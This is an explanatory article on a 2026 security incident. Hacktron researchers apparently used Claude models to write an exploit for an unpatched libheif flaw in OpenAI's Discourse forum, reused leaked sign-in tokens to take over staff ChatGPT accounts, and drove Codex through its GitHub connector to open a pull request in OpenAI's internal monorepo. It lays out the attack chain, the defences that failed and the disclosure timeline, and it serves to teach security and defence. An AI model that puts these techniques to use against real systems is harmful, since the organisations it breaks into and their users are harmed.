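# What Hacktron's Claude-assisted access to OpenAI's code says about AI labs' own security

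## What an AI lab has to protect, and the terms needed

In July 2026 Harsh Jaiswal, Mohan Pedhapati and Rahul Maini, three security researchers at the firm Hacktron, took over ChatGPT accounts belonging to OpenAI employees. Through one account they reached the private store that holds OpenAI's source code, proposed one harmless change there as proof, and stopped. *Hacking OpenAI*, written under their online names, rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob (2026), puts the time from first discovery to code access at less than 72 hours. They had worked with Claude, the family of AI models made by Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival. When the story came out in September, most of the attention went to the fact that a competitor's commercial product had helped three people break into one of the best-funded technology companies in the world. Matt Fredrikson, who runs the AI security company Gray Swan, said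 that anyone could do the same to a company like OpenAI for $200 a month, according to *Дослідники використали Claude з Anthropic для злому OpenAI* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report. That is slightly overstated, because the researchers used two Claude models and the earlier one was a special version open only to qualified security professionals, according to *外媒曝：黑客用Anthropic的Claude入侵了OpenAI* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Wall Street Journal article that broke the story.

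*Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude* (Deutscher, 2026) describes Hacktron as a venture-backed startup, and CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* places the three researchers in India. Hacktron sells security testing and tools, so its account of breaking into OpenAI is also an advertisement.

### What there is to steal

AI labs are the companies that develop the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They hold four kinds of assets that outsiders want: model weights, unpublished methods, staff accounts and messages, and customer data. A thief gains something different from each, and some are far easier to steal than others.

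A trained model is, in storage, a very large set of numbers called model weights. Training sets those numbers, at great expense, and whoever copies them has the model without paying for the training. The thief also gets out from under the lab's supervision. When people use ChatGPT, OpenAI can refuse requests, watch for misuse and close accounts, and it can do none of this to a copy running on somebody else's machines. The closest legal comparison is an open-weight model, which anyone may download and run. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, reports that safety advocates worry about such models partly because users can sometimes strip away their guardrails. (The hack in that title is a different one from the same month, in which OpenAI's own models broke into the AI company Hugging Face.)

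Weights are also the largest files a lab owns. 凤凰网 puts them at trillions of numbers. At two bytes per number, a common format, one trillion numbers take up two terabytes. A connection of one gigabit per second could copy that in about four and a half hours. If the lab limits all traffic leaving the machines that hold the weights to one megabit per second, the same copy takes about 185 days. Size therefore helps protect the weights, provided the lab enforces the limit. A thief would also need many specialised chips to run the stolen model. RAND, an American research institute, wrote its security levels for AI labs with the theft of weights in mind.

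Algorithmic secrets are the unpublished methods a lab uses to build and train its models, and many of them are written into its code. A competitor with its own chips and data could use stolen secrets to build a better model, or an equally good one for less money, but stealing them would not provide a finished model. Deutscher quotes the Journal's sources as saying that the store Hacktron reached contains "OpenAI's algorithmic secrets". 凤凰网 adds that, according to people familiar with OpenAI's systems, the store should not contain model weights. These sources are anonymous, and the researchers say they deliberately did not look, so nobody outside OpenAI can say much more about the contents.

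Code is much smaller than model weights, so limiting outgoing traffic protects it less. When Anthropic accidentally published the source code of its programming tool Claude Code in March 2026, the leak ran to around 500,000 lines in roughly 1,900 files, according to Fortune (2026). At 40 characters a line, that is 20 megabytes, or one hundred-thousandth of the two terabytes above. A traffic limit that would delay the theft of weights by half a year would let this code through in under three minutes. Methods can also leak without any file being copied, since an engineer can explain a good idea in a paragraph. CryptoSlate, following the New York Times, reports that in 2023 an intruder took details of OpenAI's designs from staff conversations in an internal forum, without reaching any code or the systems on which the company builds its models.

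Messages can therefore be valuable in themselves, while staff accounts are valuable mostly for the access they give. An intruder can often use an account without its password by stealing a token, a string of letters and digits that a service accepts as proof that somebody has already logged in. A token is tiny, and it works for whoever holds it until it expires or the company cancels it. A lab can cancel a stolen token in moments, but it has no way to disable a stolen copy of its code.

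Customer data includes the conversations people have with a chatbot and the files they upload. A breach of this data mainly harms the customers, who may face fraud or have things they typed in confidence made public. A rival lab gains little from it. Companies distinguish customer data from other material when they discuss breaches. After the Claude Code leak, an Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune that the leak contained no sensitive customer data or credentials. OpenAI's executives reportedly kept the 2023 intrusion from the public because the intruder had not obtained information about customers or partners. Such assurances can be accurate without showing how much a competitor could have learned.

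### One employee and one login

The four kinds of asset are stored in different systems, but the same people use all of those systems. The example of Nadia, an invented OpenAI engineer, shows why this matters.

Nadia wants to answer a question on OpenAI's public help forum, which runs on Discourse, discussion software from another company. She has no separate password for the forum, so she presses "Sign in with OpenAI". Her browser takes her to OpenAI's login server, where she proves who she is, and the server sends her back to the forum with confirmation of her identity. This is called single sign-on (SSO), and it lets her use one login for several services. One advantage is that the forum never handles her password, so a thief who copies the forum's database won't find a password to try elsewhere.

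The tradeoff is that security now depends heavily on the login system and on how carefully its operators separate services. The proof of identity Nadia obtains for the forum should work only there. If it also opens ChatGPT, her ChatGPT account is only as safe as the forum software, which OpenAI did not write. In July 2026, tokens from the forum's server did work on ChatGPT, according to 凤凰网. Bradbury (2026) points out in *Researchers used Claude to hack OpenAI* that some of these tokens belonged to staff, because employees signed in to the forum alongside ordinary users.

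Nadia uses the same identity for ChatGPT and for Codex, OpenAI's AI tool for writing and editing code. Codex is not much use to her until it can see the code she works on, so she sets up a connector, a standing link that lets an AI product act in another service. She connects Codex to GitHub, where many companies, including OpenAI, keep their code. Once she approves the link, Codex can read and propose code on GitHub within the limits of the permission, even when she is away from her desk, and she doesn't have to approve the link again. She may also connect Slack, for messages, and her email.

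Nadia's code is kept in an internal repository, a private store of a company's source code that also records every change. OpenAI's main one is a monorepo, a repository shared by many projects. To change something, she opens a pull request, which is a proposed change that colleagues review before one of them adds ("merges") it to the shared code. GitHub lets a company require approval from the people responsible for that part of the code and block the change until automated tests pass.

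Plumb (2026), in *Monorepos make coding agents more useful*, explains that GitHub's access permissions apply to a repository as a whole. A company can use them to keep Nadia out of a repository, but not to show her one folder of a monorepo and hide the next. The rules on reviews and merging restrict what enters the code, not what she can read. A pull request like Hacktron's therefore shows that an outsider can propose a change from inside, which is already serious, but not that they can alter the software OpenAI runs.

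Suppose somebody uses Nadia's ChatGPT account without her permission, which is called an account takeover. The intruder types a request into Codex, and Codex sends it over the link that Nadia approved. GitHub receives a valid credential and responds as designed, so the intruder needs neither her GitHub password nor a flaw in GitHub. An extra security code on her GitHub login would probably not help, since she already entered it when she set up the link. The same goes for every other service she has connected. rootxharsh and colleagues wrote that what they could theoretically reach was "huge, including GitHub, Slack and emails". However, they used only the GitHub link, and an account leads only to the services its owner has connected.

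A coding tool makes such an account more useful to an intruder than a password alone would be. Erik Avakian, a former security chief for the state of Pennsylvania, told Plumb that AI coding agents can find the important parts of a codebase much faster than a human attacker searching by hand. In a monorepo, that search can reach a great deal of code. Avakian does not think monorepos are dangerous on their own. He says a company should first know which identity each coding agent acts under, what that identity can read and change, and which other systems it can reach. He would give agents their own identities, with narrow permissions and credentials that expire quickly, instead of an employee's existing access. GitHub already supports some of this through a type of integration whose tokens last one hour and which a company can limit to chosen repositories.

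Avakian accepts that none of that divides up the inside of a monorepo. He thinks keeping two pieces of code in one repository may add risk for no good reason if they need truly different protection. For an AI lab, the obvious candidates for separation are its training methods and its ordinary product code. By separating them, the company would lose some of the convenience that led it to a monorepo, for both its engineers and its AI tools.

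### Flaws, exploits and fixes that never arrive

Intruders usually get in through a flaw, a mistake in software. To gain access, an attacker also needs an exploit, a working program or input that takes advantage of the flaw. If a flaw makes a program crash, specialists may need days or weeks to find a way to use it to take control, and some flaws never allow that. Much of the argument about Claude's part in the episode concerns this work of turning a flaw into an exploit.

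Among the most serious results is remote code execution, which means an attacker can run code of their choosing on someone else's computer over a network. A specially prepared image uploaded to the forum could let an attacker run commands on its server, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic's Claude helped cybersecurity researchers breach OpenAI* (2026). The attacker could then generally read whatever the forum software can read, including members' login tokens.

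The flaw was in libheif, a free library that decodes an image format common on iPhones, rather than in code written by Discourse's developers. Discourse used other programs to convert certain photo files, and those programs relied on libheif. Most software relies on libraries like this. Distributors such as Debian, which makes a widely used version of the Linux operating system, package the libraries and often keep an older, stable version in use for years. When a library's developers fix a flaw in their newest version, someone has to add a copy of the fix, called a backport, to the older one.

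If nobody makes the backport, users of the old version stay exposed while the repaired code is public, and an attentive reader can compare the two versions to work out what was wrong. rootxharsh and colleagues describe such a case. The developers of libheif had changed the faulty code a year earlier but had not labelled the change as a security fix, and it never reached the package that Discourse used. A maintainer with hundreds of changes to sort through could easily pass over an unlabelled one. This kind of oversight is more dangerous than it used to be because an AI model can read through old changes with little effort.

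### Bug bounties and coordinated disclosure

Breaking into a company's computers is a crime in most countries, so security researchers want permission first. A bug bounty is a programme that pays outsiders for reporting security flaws within a stated scope. The company lists the systems people may test and the conduct it forbids, and it usually pays more for more serious flaws. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's programme also offers a "safe harbour", a promise not to pursue researchers for taking part. Many companies receive reports through a specialist platform. OpenAI uses Bugcrowd, and Discourse uses HackerOne.

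A bounty programme's stated scope decides how much permission a researcher has. OpenAI paid Hacktron $6,500 for the flaw on OpenAI's side, and noted that its programme explicitly excluded testing against the Discourse-hosted forum. A second article on the Chinese site, 凤凰网's *三人团队、一个Claude，攻破OpenAI内部代码库* (2026), treats the whole operation as authorised testing. OpenAI's note does not support that for the first half, when the researchers entered through the excluded forum. A criminal would have ignored the scope too. This is a standing difficulty with bounties, because they direct honest effort towards the systems a company has thought to list.

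Someone who finds a flaw also has to decide when to tell the public. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder reports the flaw privately to whoever can repair it, waits while they prepare a fix and users install it, and then publishes the details. Finders often set a deadline so that a slow company cannot bury the report. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws, popularized a 90-day deadline.

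The dates in this case show why publication can have to wait even after a flaw is fixed. Hacktron reported to OpenAI and to Discourse on 25 July, and OpenAI confirmed its fix about 14 hours after the first report. Discourse had a fix ready on 27 July and published a security notice the next day. But many organisations run Discourse on their own servers, where an ordinary update through the web interface might not replace the faulty library, libheif, so they had to rebuild the installation. Hacktron had meanwhile begun to trace libheif through other companies' products, including Slack and GitHub Enterprise. A full technical account in July would have helped attackers target anyone still running the faulty library. OpenAI paid the bounty and closed the report on 1 September. Hacktron published on 13 September, fifty days after its first report, and the Wall Street Journal ran the story four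 days later.

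## From a public forum to OpenAI's internal code, 23 to 25 July 2026

Hacktron had been studying AI labs for a few months when its researchers turned to OpenAI's help forum. Members could sign in with their OpenAI identity, and the researchers guessed that whoever controlled the forum might be able to use it to get into other OpenAI services. They had already looked at Discourse, the software that runs the forum, and concluded that its own code would be hard to attack, so they targeted the software it depends on.

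rootxharsh and colleagues lay out their route as nine links: the image library libheif, Debian's package of that library, the image converter ImageMagick, Discourse, OpenAI's forum, OpenAI's sign-in system, ChatGPT and Codex accounts, the connection to GitHub, and the internal repository. Two separate flaws made the route possible. The flaw in libheif came to Discourse through other people's software, and it got the researchers into the forum. The flaw in the sign-in system was OpenAI's own, and it got them from the forum into ChatGPT. Most of the other links worked as their owners had set them up to work.

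### The library flaw and the missing backport

libheif decodes images in the HEIF family of formats, which iPhones use for photos. A decoder relies on numbers inside the image file, and a stranger may have written that file. Cornelißen (2026), who checked Hacktron's account against the published security notices for *Von der Backport-Lücke zum OpenAI-Konto*, reports that the error was in the code that lays one picture over another. A specially made file could cause libheif to read and write beyond the memory it had reserved. The neighbouring memory may hold values that determine what the program does next, so an attacker who overwrites them may be able to take control of the program. The usual safeguard is to check the numbers before using them.

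Accounts differ on when libheif's developers fixed the code. Deutscher agrees with Hacktron that they did so about a year before the discovery. Cornelißen identifies the flaw as CVE-2026-32882 in the public catalogue of software flaws, and says that it was published on 19 May 2026 and fixed in libheif version 1.22.0. Both accounts can be right if the developers changed the code in 2025 and announced the security problem only in May. This seems the most likely explanation, though Hacktron wrote of several missing fixes and the accounts may concern different ones. A social media post reproduced on Intruder's *CVE-2026-84383* (2026), a page in a security firm's catalogue of flaws, also connects CVE-2026-32882 with Hacktron's research, which modestly supports Cornelißen's identification.

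Debian was responsible for the next link. Before 19 May its maintainers may have had only the unlabelled change to go on. After that they had a public notice, 67 days before Hacktron got in. At the time of the attack, both current versions of Debian still came with a vulnerable libheif. Debian fixed the flaw on 8 August, two weeks after the break-in, along with eleven others in libheif. Ubuntu, a Linux system built largely from Debian's packages, was quicker. Vulners (2026), a database of flaws and fixes, lists the same flaw alongside Ubuntu's libheif notice of 18 June. So a backport within a month was possible, and one from Debian could have stopped this attack at the second link, provided Discourse had picked up the new package.

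Accounts also differ on how serious the flaw was. Cornelißen gives it 7.1 on the industry's ten-point severity scale, while other accounts give 8.8. Those accounts may have confused it with a different memory error in libheif, in the code that assembles a picture from tiles, which Intruder rates 8.8 and which the developers also fixed in version 1.22.0. For the flaw that Cornelißen identified, 7.1 is the better figure. Neither score is a good measure of the danger to OpenAI, because the scale rates the library by itself and doesn't account for what else is on the server, which in this case held login tokens belonging to OpenAI staff.

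A member's file could reach the faulty decoder because FastImage, the tool Discourse normally uses to examine pictures, cannot read HEIF. Discourse therefore passed HEIF files to ImageMagick, which called libheif. Hacktron's *HEIF Heist*, a page on the firm's wider research into libheif, describes the Discourse attack as "authenticated", meaning the attacker needed an account, which is not much of an obstacle on a public help forum.

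ImageMagick has a security policy in which an operator can list the formats to accept. If Discourse had used it to refuse HEIF files, attackers could not have reached this flaw, though members with iPhones would have been inconvenienced. But someone at Discourse would first have had to know that libheif was there. Its developers had not chosen libheif, which came with ImageMagick and the copy of Debian on which they build their software. Cornelißen points out that it appears in none of Discourse's lists of components, so a scan of those lists would have missed it. He advises companies to rebuild regularly from the underlying system, which is good advice in general but would not have helped in July, because Debian had no fixed package.

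If Discourse had run the converter in a sandbox, a closed-off process with no access to the rest of the server, an attacker who took over the converter would have found very little there. Discourse added a sandbox within two days of Hacktron's report, but it had some reason to do so earlier. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-55420* (2026) records a different flaw, published on 9 July, through which a PDF upload could run code on a Discourse server in certain unusual configurations. Both flaws came from processing strangers' files without isolating that work from the rest of the server.

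Isolation also protects for longer than updating. Another libheif flaw, which Intruder rates at 9.8, appeared in the public catalogue on 18 September. It affects versions from 1.22.0 until 1.23.2, so a company that promptly installed 1.22.0 in May to remove the old flaw also introduced the new one.

Discourse did have one ordinary defence in place, which delayed the researchers for most of a day. Address space layout randomisation (ASLR) places a program's data at unpredictable locations in memory, so an attacker who can overwrite memory does not know which locations to target. Hacktron's exploit of 24 July worked only with ASLR switched off, until a newer Claude model, released that evening, produced a version that bypassed it. Deutscher describes ASLR as OpenAI's safeguard, but Cornelißen describes it as part of Discourse's standard configuration, which is more plausible because Discourse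 ran the server.

Somebody might also have noticed the attack while it was going on, because failed attempts of this kind tend to crash the image decoder. Cornelißen reports that Hacktron uploaded thousands of images and caused repeated crashes in its later work on other companies, and that as far as the firm knows, only Shopify noticed. Counting crashes takes little effort and works against flaws that nobody has catalogued yet.

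### The sign-in flaw

Hacktron now had administrative control of an OpenAI-branded forum that ran on Discourse's servers, including access to its private messages and members' details. Without a further flaw, the breach would have been embarrassing but would not have reached OpenAI's code.

The server also held tokens from "Sign in with OpenAI". Such a token should limit both which service accepts it and what its holder can do there. The forum's tokens lacked the first limit, so they also worked on ChatGPT. Plumb adds that the takeover worked "without further interaction" from people who had logged in to the forum. They did not have to click a link or type a password into a fake page, so training staff to spot fraudulent emails would not have protected them.

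Hacktron calls the cause a misconfiguration in OpenAI's identity infrastructure. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI says its repair was to narrow the permissions of the forum's login tokens and cancel the affected tokens and sessions, so the tokens had presumably carried more permission than a discussion forum needs. Limiting each token to the service that requested it is a standard precaution that only OpenAI could have taken. OpenAI could also have told employees to use a separate identity on the public forum, which would have protected them but not customers.

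When The Hacker News published *Claude Opus 5 Helped Researchers Take Over OpenAI Staff Accounts* (2026) on 19 September, OpenAI had still not publicly described the login flaw. It was therefore unclear whether the server kept usable tokens from old logins, which would have exposed everyone who had signed in over a long period at once, or whether an intruder had to catch tokens as people signed in, which would have limited the danger to those who visited while the intruder was there. rootxharsh and colleagues write that the weakness lasted "until two months ago", but they don't say when it began. It is also not public whether OpenAI searched its older records for anyone who had used the flaw before Hacktron did.

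It is also unclear how many services could have given an attacker the same access. Hacktron maintains that the step from the forum to ChatGPT did not depend on Discourse, and that any service with OpenAI sign-in would have worked, as Cornelißen reports. This is the most serious claim anyone has made about the flaw, and it rests on Hacktron's word. If it is right, an attacker who found libheif repaired could have looked for a weakness in another service that accepted OpenAI logins, so the safety of staff accounts depended on the least secure of those services. Discourse's repair would have blocked only the route through Discourse, while OpenAI's repair blocked the route from every such service.

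### From a staff account to a pull request

The researchers took over several employees' ChatGPT accounts and continued with one whose Codex was connected to OpenAI's GitHub organisation. Requiring a fresh login whenever someone opens a staff account from an unfamiliar machine might have stopped them at this point. Nobody has said whether OpenAI had such a check in July.

Two Chinese summaries of the Wall Street Journal's report, one from 凤凰网 and the other 张's *3个人+Claude，攻进OpenAI核心代码库！AI正在降低黑客门槛*, say that the forum tokens could be used directly on OpenAI's GitHub. Hacktron's own account, which describes a less direct route through ChatGPT and Codex, is more believable. The difference matters for the remedy because OpenAI and its employee decided what Codex could reach.

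Erik Avakian, the former Pennsylvania security chief, told Plumb that a coding agent that only needs to read code should not be able to write it. That rule would have prevented the researchers from opening their pull request. They could still have read the code, which is the greater danger for a company worried about its algorithmic secrets. Short of splitting up the monorepo, OpenAI could have required the employee to give approval again before Codex opened it.

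The last link was OpenAI's monorepo, hosted on GitHub. Hacktron's pull request there is number 1186742. GitHub numbers pull requests and reported issues in one series for each repository, so Hacktron's was one entry among more than a million. 张 reports that it proposed adding the words "Hacktron AI Team PoC" (for proof of concept) and links to the researchers' social media accounts to a documentation file, and OpenAI did not accept it.

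The pull request was a good choice of evidence. It showed that the account and the GitHub connection worked, and that the connection allowed writing as well as reading. It also left a dated entry in OpenAI's own records, under the employee's name, which OpenAI could check without taking the researchers' word for it. Researchers often prove access by copying something secret, which leaves them holding the secret.

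The researchers say they chose this method to avoid learning anything sensitive. Plumb writes that they stopped short of reading source code, but other accounts make that doubtful. According to 张, they read files in the monorepo through ChatGPT and stopped when they realised they might be touching sensitive data. OpenAI's review found "limited reads", but two Chinese versions of its statement differ on what was read. In 张's version it was information about private repositories and code changes, while 凤凰网's version includes code, though not a wholesale copy.

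Part of the disagreement may come from how Codex works. To edit a file, it normally loads a copy of the repository, so even a harmless change leaves signs in the logs that code was read. That doesn't entirely explain 张's version, in which the researchers sent the pull request before they stopped. The safest conclusion is that a small amount of internal material passed through the employee's account, and that nobody outside OpenAI and Hacktron knows what it was.

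### The timeline

All the hours below are in UTC and come from Hacktron's timeline. Debian's date comes from Cornelißen.

| Date and time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 July | Hacktron starts on the forum software's image uploads and finds that Debian's libheif lacks security fixes |
| 24 July | Hacktron has an exploit that works only with ASLR off |
| 25 July, 05:00–06:00 | Hacktron runs code on OpenAI's forum server and gains administrative access |
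| 25 July, 08:00–10:00 | Hacktron reports to OpenAI through Bugcrowd |
| 25 July, 13:30–15:30 | Hacktron enters an employee's account, opens the pull request, updates its report and stops |
| 25 July, 22:49 | OpenAI confirms that it has fixed the problem on its side |
| 25 July, hour not given | Hacktron reports to Discourse through HackerOne |
| 26 July | Discourse replies |
| 27 July | Discourse has a fix ready and adds the sandbox |
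| 28 July | Discourse publishes its security notice |
| 8 August | Debian repairs its libheif package |

Deutscher dates the work on the exploit to 23 and 24 June, which is a month too early. According to Hacktron's timeline, Discourse replied on Sunday the 26th and had its fix by Monday. In 2026, the 26th was a Sunday in July but a Friday in June. 张, following the Wall Street Journal, also dates the start of the work to 23 July.

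A smaller discrepancy is the date the operation began. *Researchers use AI to find widespread software decoder flaw* (Johnson, 2026) and 凤凰网 both date the discovery to 25 July. Hacktron's timeline labels that morning "Initial Finding", but the text of the post describes the researchers working on the image uploads two days earlier. The whole operation lasted at most 63.5 hours if counted from the 23rd, which fits Hacktron's claim of less than 72, but only about ten if counted from the 25th.

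The order of events on the Saturday is awkward for Hacktron. When the researchers sent their report, between 08:00 and 10:00, they had already "confirmed the cross-product impact", according to their timeline, meaning they knew that control of the forum reached other OpenAI products. They entered the employee's account and opened the pull request hours later, after OpenAI had received the report.

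One argument for what they did is that a company can easily underrate a report that a forum bug might expose staff accounts, and this one arrived between 1 and 3 a.m. on a Saturday in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters. After opening the pull request, the researchers also contacted friends at OpenAI directly. But OpenAI already had a description of the problem, and the employee had not agreed to let anyone into the account. The additional testing showed that the chain ended in the monorepo, which the first report could not establish. It is hard to say whether OpenAI needed to know that before it acted. OpenAI confirmed the fix about seven hours and twenty minutes after the researchers stopped, but has not said when it began work or which message prompted it.

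Discourse's dates conflict as well. According to 张, the company says it fixed the flaw on 25 July, the day it received the report. Hacktron says Discourse first replied on the 26th and had a fix ready on the 27th. Discourse may have protected the forums on its own servers first and then prepared a version for everyone else, which would make both accounts roughly right, but neither company has explained it that way. Organisations that run Discourse themselves had no instructions until 28 July. Debian's repaired package was still eleven days away, so Discourse must have provided the protection some other way.

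### How good the evidence is

About a dozen articles describe the break-in, but most depend on Hacktron's post, so their agreement adds little evidence. Johnson takes his dates from the researchers' timeline and had asked OpenAI for comment. OpenAI did not answer Plumb before publication.

The main facts have better support than that. OpenAI confirmed two problems, one in Discourse and one in the configuration of its own sign-in system, as 凤凰网 reports. It cancelled tokens, paid for the finding on its side, and acknowledged that its GitHub records showed reads of private repositories. Discourse published a security notice. The notices on libheif and Debian's late repair support the account of the missing backport, and Hacktron controls none of those. A company is unlikely to confirm an intrusion into its own code that did not happen, so there is little reason to doubt that the researchers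 got as far as they say.

The finer details are less certain because they come from Hacktron. These include the exact hours, the number of accounts and the claim that any service with OpenAI sign-in would have worked equally well. Hacktron also says that testing stopped at about 15:30, which OpenAI could check against its logs and has not publicly disputed. The hour of OpenAI's fix comes from Hacktron's record of the correspondence.

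The researchers did not test some of the most alarming possibilities. They did not open Slack or email through the employee's account, so it is unknown whether that employee had connected either. They also did not find out how much of the monorepo Codex would have let them copy, or whether copying it would have set off an alarm. The Hacktron page on the library research mentions a "Dump of OpenAI private repositories" only in a list of things the bug could have allowed.

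They also did not try to get a change into OpenAI's software. A reviewer could easily refuse an edit that puts a security firm's name into a documentation file. A small, plausible change to working code, sent from a trusted colleague's account, would have been a much harder test of OpenAI's reviewers.

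## How much of the work Claude did

Cornelißen quotes Hacktron as writing that the hacking was not completely autonomous and that "skilled human guidance remained important". The details mostly support this. People made nearly all the decisions, and Claude's one job was writing the exploit, which until recently took a specialist.

### Who did what

The researchers picked OpenAI and suspected the sign-in system before they had any way to test it. On 23 July, they also noticed that the forum handled iPhone photos in an unusual way. According to rootxharsh and colleagues, they then opened a session with Claude Opus 4.8, gave it a copy of the forum software and asked it to check the installed libheif for security problems. After a while, Claude reported that some fixes were missing. This work was useful and would have been tedious for a person, but the team had already narrowed the search from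 the whole company to one library.

Opus 4.8 then wrote an exploit that worked only with the forum's memory protection, ASLR, switched off. Several more sessions failed to produce one that worked reliably with ASLR on. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on the evening of 24 July. The researchers gave it the same problem, and it had a working exploit within three hours.

Those three hours need qualification. Cornelißen explains that the first working version ran on the researchers' Mac, which has a different type of processor from the forum's server and manages memory differently, so the exploit had to be adapted. Cornelißen says the model did this, while the security blogger Rod Trent (2026), in *Claude Didn’t Hack OpenAI. OpenAI’s OpSec Did*, credits the team. Most likely the researchers gave the instructions and the model wrote most of the code. The adapted exploit was running on OpenAI's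 forum by 06:00 UTC the next morning. If "evening" means after 18:00 UTC, the job took up to twelve hours, which is a better measure of the model's speed than three.

Claude's known role was much smaller after that. Trent credits the three researchers with building the test setup, finding the sign-in flaw and deciding not to take source code. The pull request came from Codex, OpenAI's own product, following instructions the researchers gave it through the employee's account.

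### Two models, a day apart

Opus 5 was released in the middle of the work, which allowed an unplanned comparison of two models with most other conditions unchanged. The same people worked on the same flaw in the same software. The older model had failed over several sessions, and Opus 5 succeeded in its first evening.

Luck could explain some of the difference. If Opus 4.8 had a one-in-three chance of success in each session, it would fail four sessions in a row about 20% of the time. Hacktron hasn't said how many sessions it ran, or how often Opus 5 would succeed if it started again from scratch.

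The bigger problem is that Opus 5 went second. By that evening the team had an exploit for the easier case, a working test setup and a day's knowledge of what didn't work. Trent writes that Opus 5 started in a new session, but a new session can still begin with old files and a better-informed request. A fairer test would run both models several times from the same starting material. Hacktron also has a business reason to publicize an overnight success, and it probably would not have written about a new model that failed.

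According to 凤凰网, the earlier model Hacktron used, which failed, was a special version for qualified security professionals. It presumably had fewer restrictions than the public version, which would have given it an advantage. This weakens the objection that Anthropic's restrictions on cybersecurity work may have held Opus 4.8 back, although Anthropic's own assessment reports that Opus 4.8 did somewhat better than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, on most cyber tests without safeguards and about the same with them.

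Anthropic also calls Opus 5 "substantially stronger" than Opus 4.8 across the board, with some of its largest gains in coding tasks that take many steps. Developing an exploit is such a task, which gives independent reason to expect a gap. Anthropic published both assessments before the break-in became public, so neither addresses Hacktron's use of the models.

The change on 24 July was in what customers could buy, which may be some way behind what AI could do. Anthropic already had a model called Mythos Preview and rated Opus 4.8 as substantially behind it on cyber capabilities. Mythos Preview might have been able to write the forum exploit months earlier, although nobody has reported trying.

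### Hacktron's earlier exploits

Hacktron had used Claude in this way before, and the earlier cases make the July result more believable. In April 2026 Mohan Pedhapati, Hacktron's chief technology officer, described the first case, in which he used Opus 4.6 to attack the chat program Discord. Like many desktop programs, Discord contains code from Google's Chrome browser, and its copy was old. Security Affairs' *AI Model Claude Opus turns bugs into exploits for just $2,283* quotes his account. The work took a week and 2.3 billion tokens (the units of text AI companies use to measure and charge for use), and Pedhapati spent about twenty hours getting the model out of dead ends. The exploit opened the calculator, a traditional harmless way to prove control of a computer.

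The flaw came from a newer version of Chrome that Anthropic's own desktop application was using at the time, according to Pedhapati. Security Affairs puts the total cost at about $6,283. The $4,000 beyond the token bill is presumably for Pedhapati's time, at $200 an hour.

The second case resembles July even more closely. PostHog makes software that shows companies how people use their products, and Hacktron was a customer. Jaiswal explains in *Breaking into PostHog* that PostHog took screenshots of web pages with an old copy of Chromium, the browser on which Chrome is based, with its sandbox turned off. Opus 4.6 produced an exploit that worked on his own machine but not on PostHog's server, where memory was laid out differently. Anthropic released Opus 4.8 at about that time. Jaiswal switched to it, and after "plenty of back-and-forth" it got through. He had control of a PostHog server about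 36 hours after he started.

| Case | Claude models | Time taken | Human help reported | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome inside Discord | Opus 4.6 | About a week | About 20 hours | Working exploit |
| PostHog | Opus 4.6, then 4.8 | About 36 hours | "Plenty of back-and-forth" | Code running on a live server |
| OpenAI's forum | Opus 4.8, then 5 | About two days | Not measured | Code running on a live server |

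In both cases that involved two models, the older model solved a simplified version of the problem but failed on the real one, which its successor then solved. Opus 4.8 was the successor in one case and the older model in the other. That makes luck a less likely explanation, although the newer model went second both times and the evidence comes from one firm. The flaws also differed in difficulty, so the times in the table don't measure progress cleanly. The OpenAI case took longer than the PostHog one even though it involved a newer model.

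A larger test, run by other people, shows how much the models differ. ExploitGym, a benchmark published in May 2026, tests whether AI agents can turn 898 real flaws in widely used software into working exploits. In the published results, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 (17%), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 120, and its predecessor GPT-5.4 on 54. Every other combination of model and agent software solved fewer than 15. Opus 4.7 did worse than the older Opus 4.6, perhaps partly because of safeguards. These scores predate Opus 5.

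A model with a 17% success rate on a benchmark can be more useful to attackers than that score suggests, because they can choose among targets and don't have to exploit every flaw. Debian's August update fixed twelve flaws in libheif. If a model had a 17% chance of exploiting each one, and the chances were independent, it would succeed with at least one about 90% of the time. The true figure would probably be lower, because flaws in one library are not independent and some are useless to an attacker.

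### The wider investigation and the $3,000

After the OpenAI break-in, Hacktron spent several more weeks looking for libheif in other companies' products, research it calls HEIF Heist. The firm says it found ways to run code on Slack, in Meta's main products, and on GitHub Enterprise, the version of GitHub that companies can run on their own servers. An attacker who controls a GitHub Enterprise server may not need an employee's ChatGPT account to reach the repositories on it, which matters for AI labs and anyone else with valuable code. Cornelißen adds that Vercel, the company behind the web framework Next.js, disclosed a related flaw on 25 August that could let an attacker run code without logging in.

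Hacktron credits OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol alongside Opus 5, and says that GPT-5.6 Sol cut exploit development to between one and three days, from first contact with a target to running code on it. OpenAI describes the same model as better at finding and fixing flaws than at "reliably carrying out end-to-end attacks". Both descriptions can be true, because Hacktron's researchers chose the targets and supervised the work, and some of their attempts succeeded only after thousands of uploads.

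All those uploads should have made the campaign easy to spot. Hacktron says only Shopify noticed, which is evidence of poor monitoring, but Hacktron would know only about companies that contacted it or visibly reacted. Another security team could have seen the crashes and quietly blocked the source. PostHog did contact Jaiswal, but only because he had pasted some of its passwords and keys into a private draft on GitHub, where an automatic scanner recognised them and alerted the company.

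Accounts differ on what the researchers' token bill of under $3,000 covered. *Indian Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude To Breach OpenAI Systems* (Kanchwala, 2026) gives the figure in a summary of the OpenAI break-in. Trent applies it to the whole HEIF Heist campaign and names Slack, Meta and GitHub Enterprise among the targets. Trent's account is more specific and is probably right, although the sum seems low for so many targets when the Chrome exploit alone cost $2,283. On either account, the tokens for the OpenAI break-in cost less than $3,000, because it was the first part of the campaign.

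Tokens were also probably the smaller part of the total cost. If the three researchers each worked twenty hours on the OpenAI chain, their time would come to $12,000 at Pedhapati's apparent rate of $200 an hour, not counting the months they had already spent studying AI labs. An amateur with $3,000 could buy the same tokens but would not know which library to look at.

### Was it the AI or the sign-in system?

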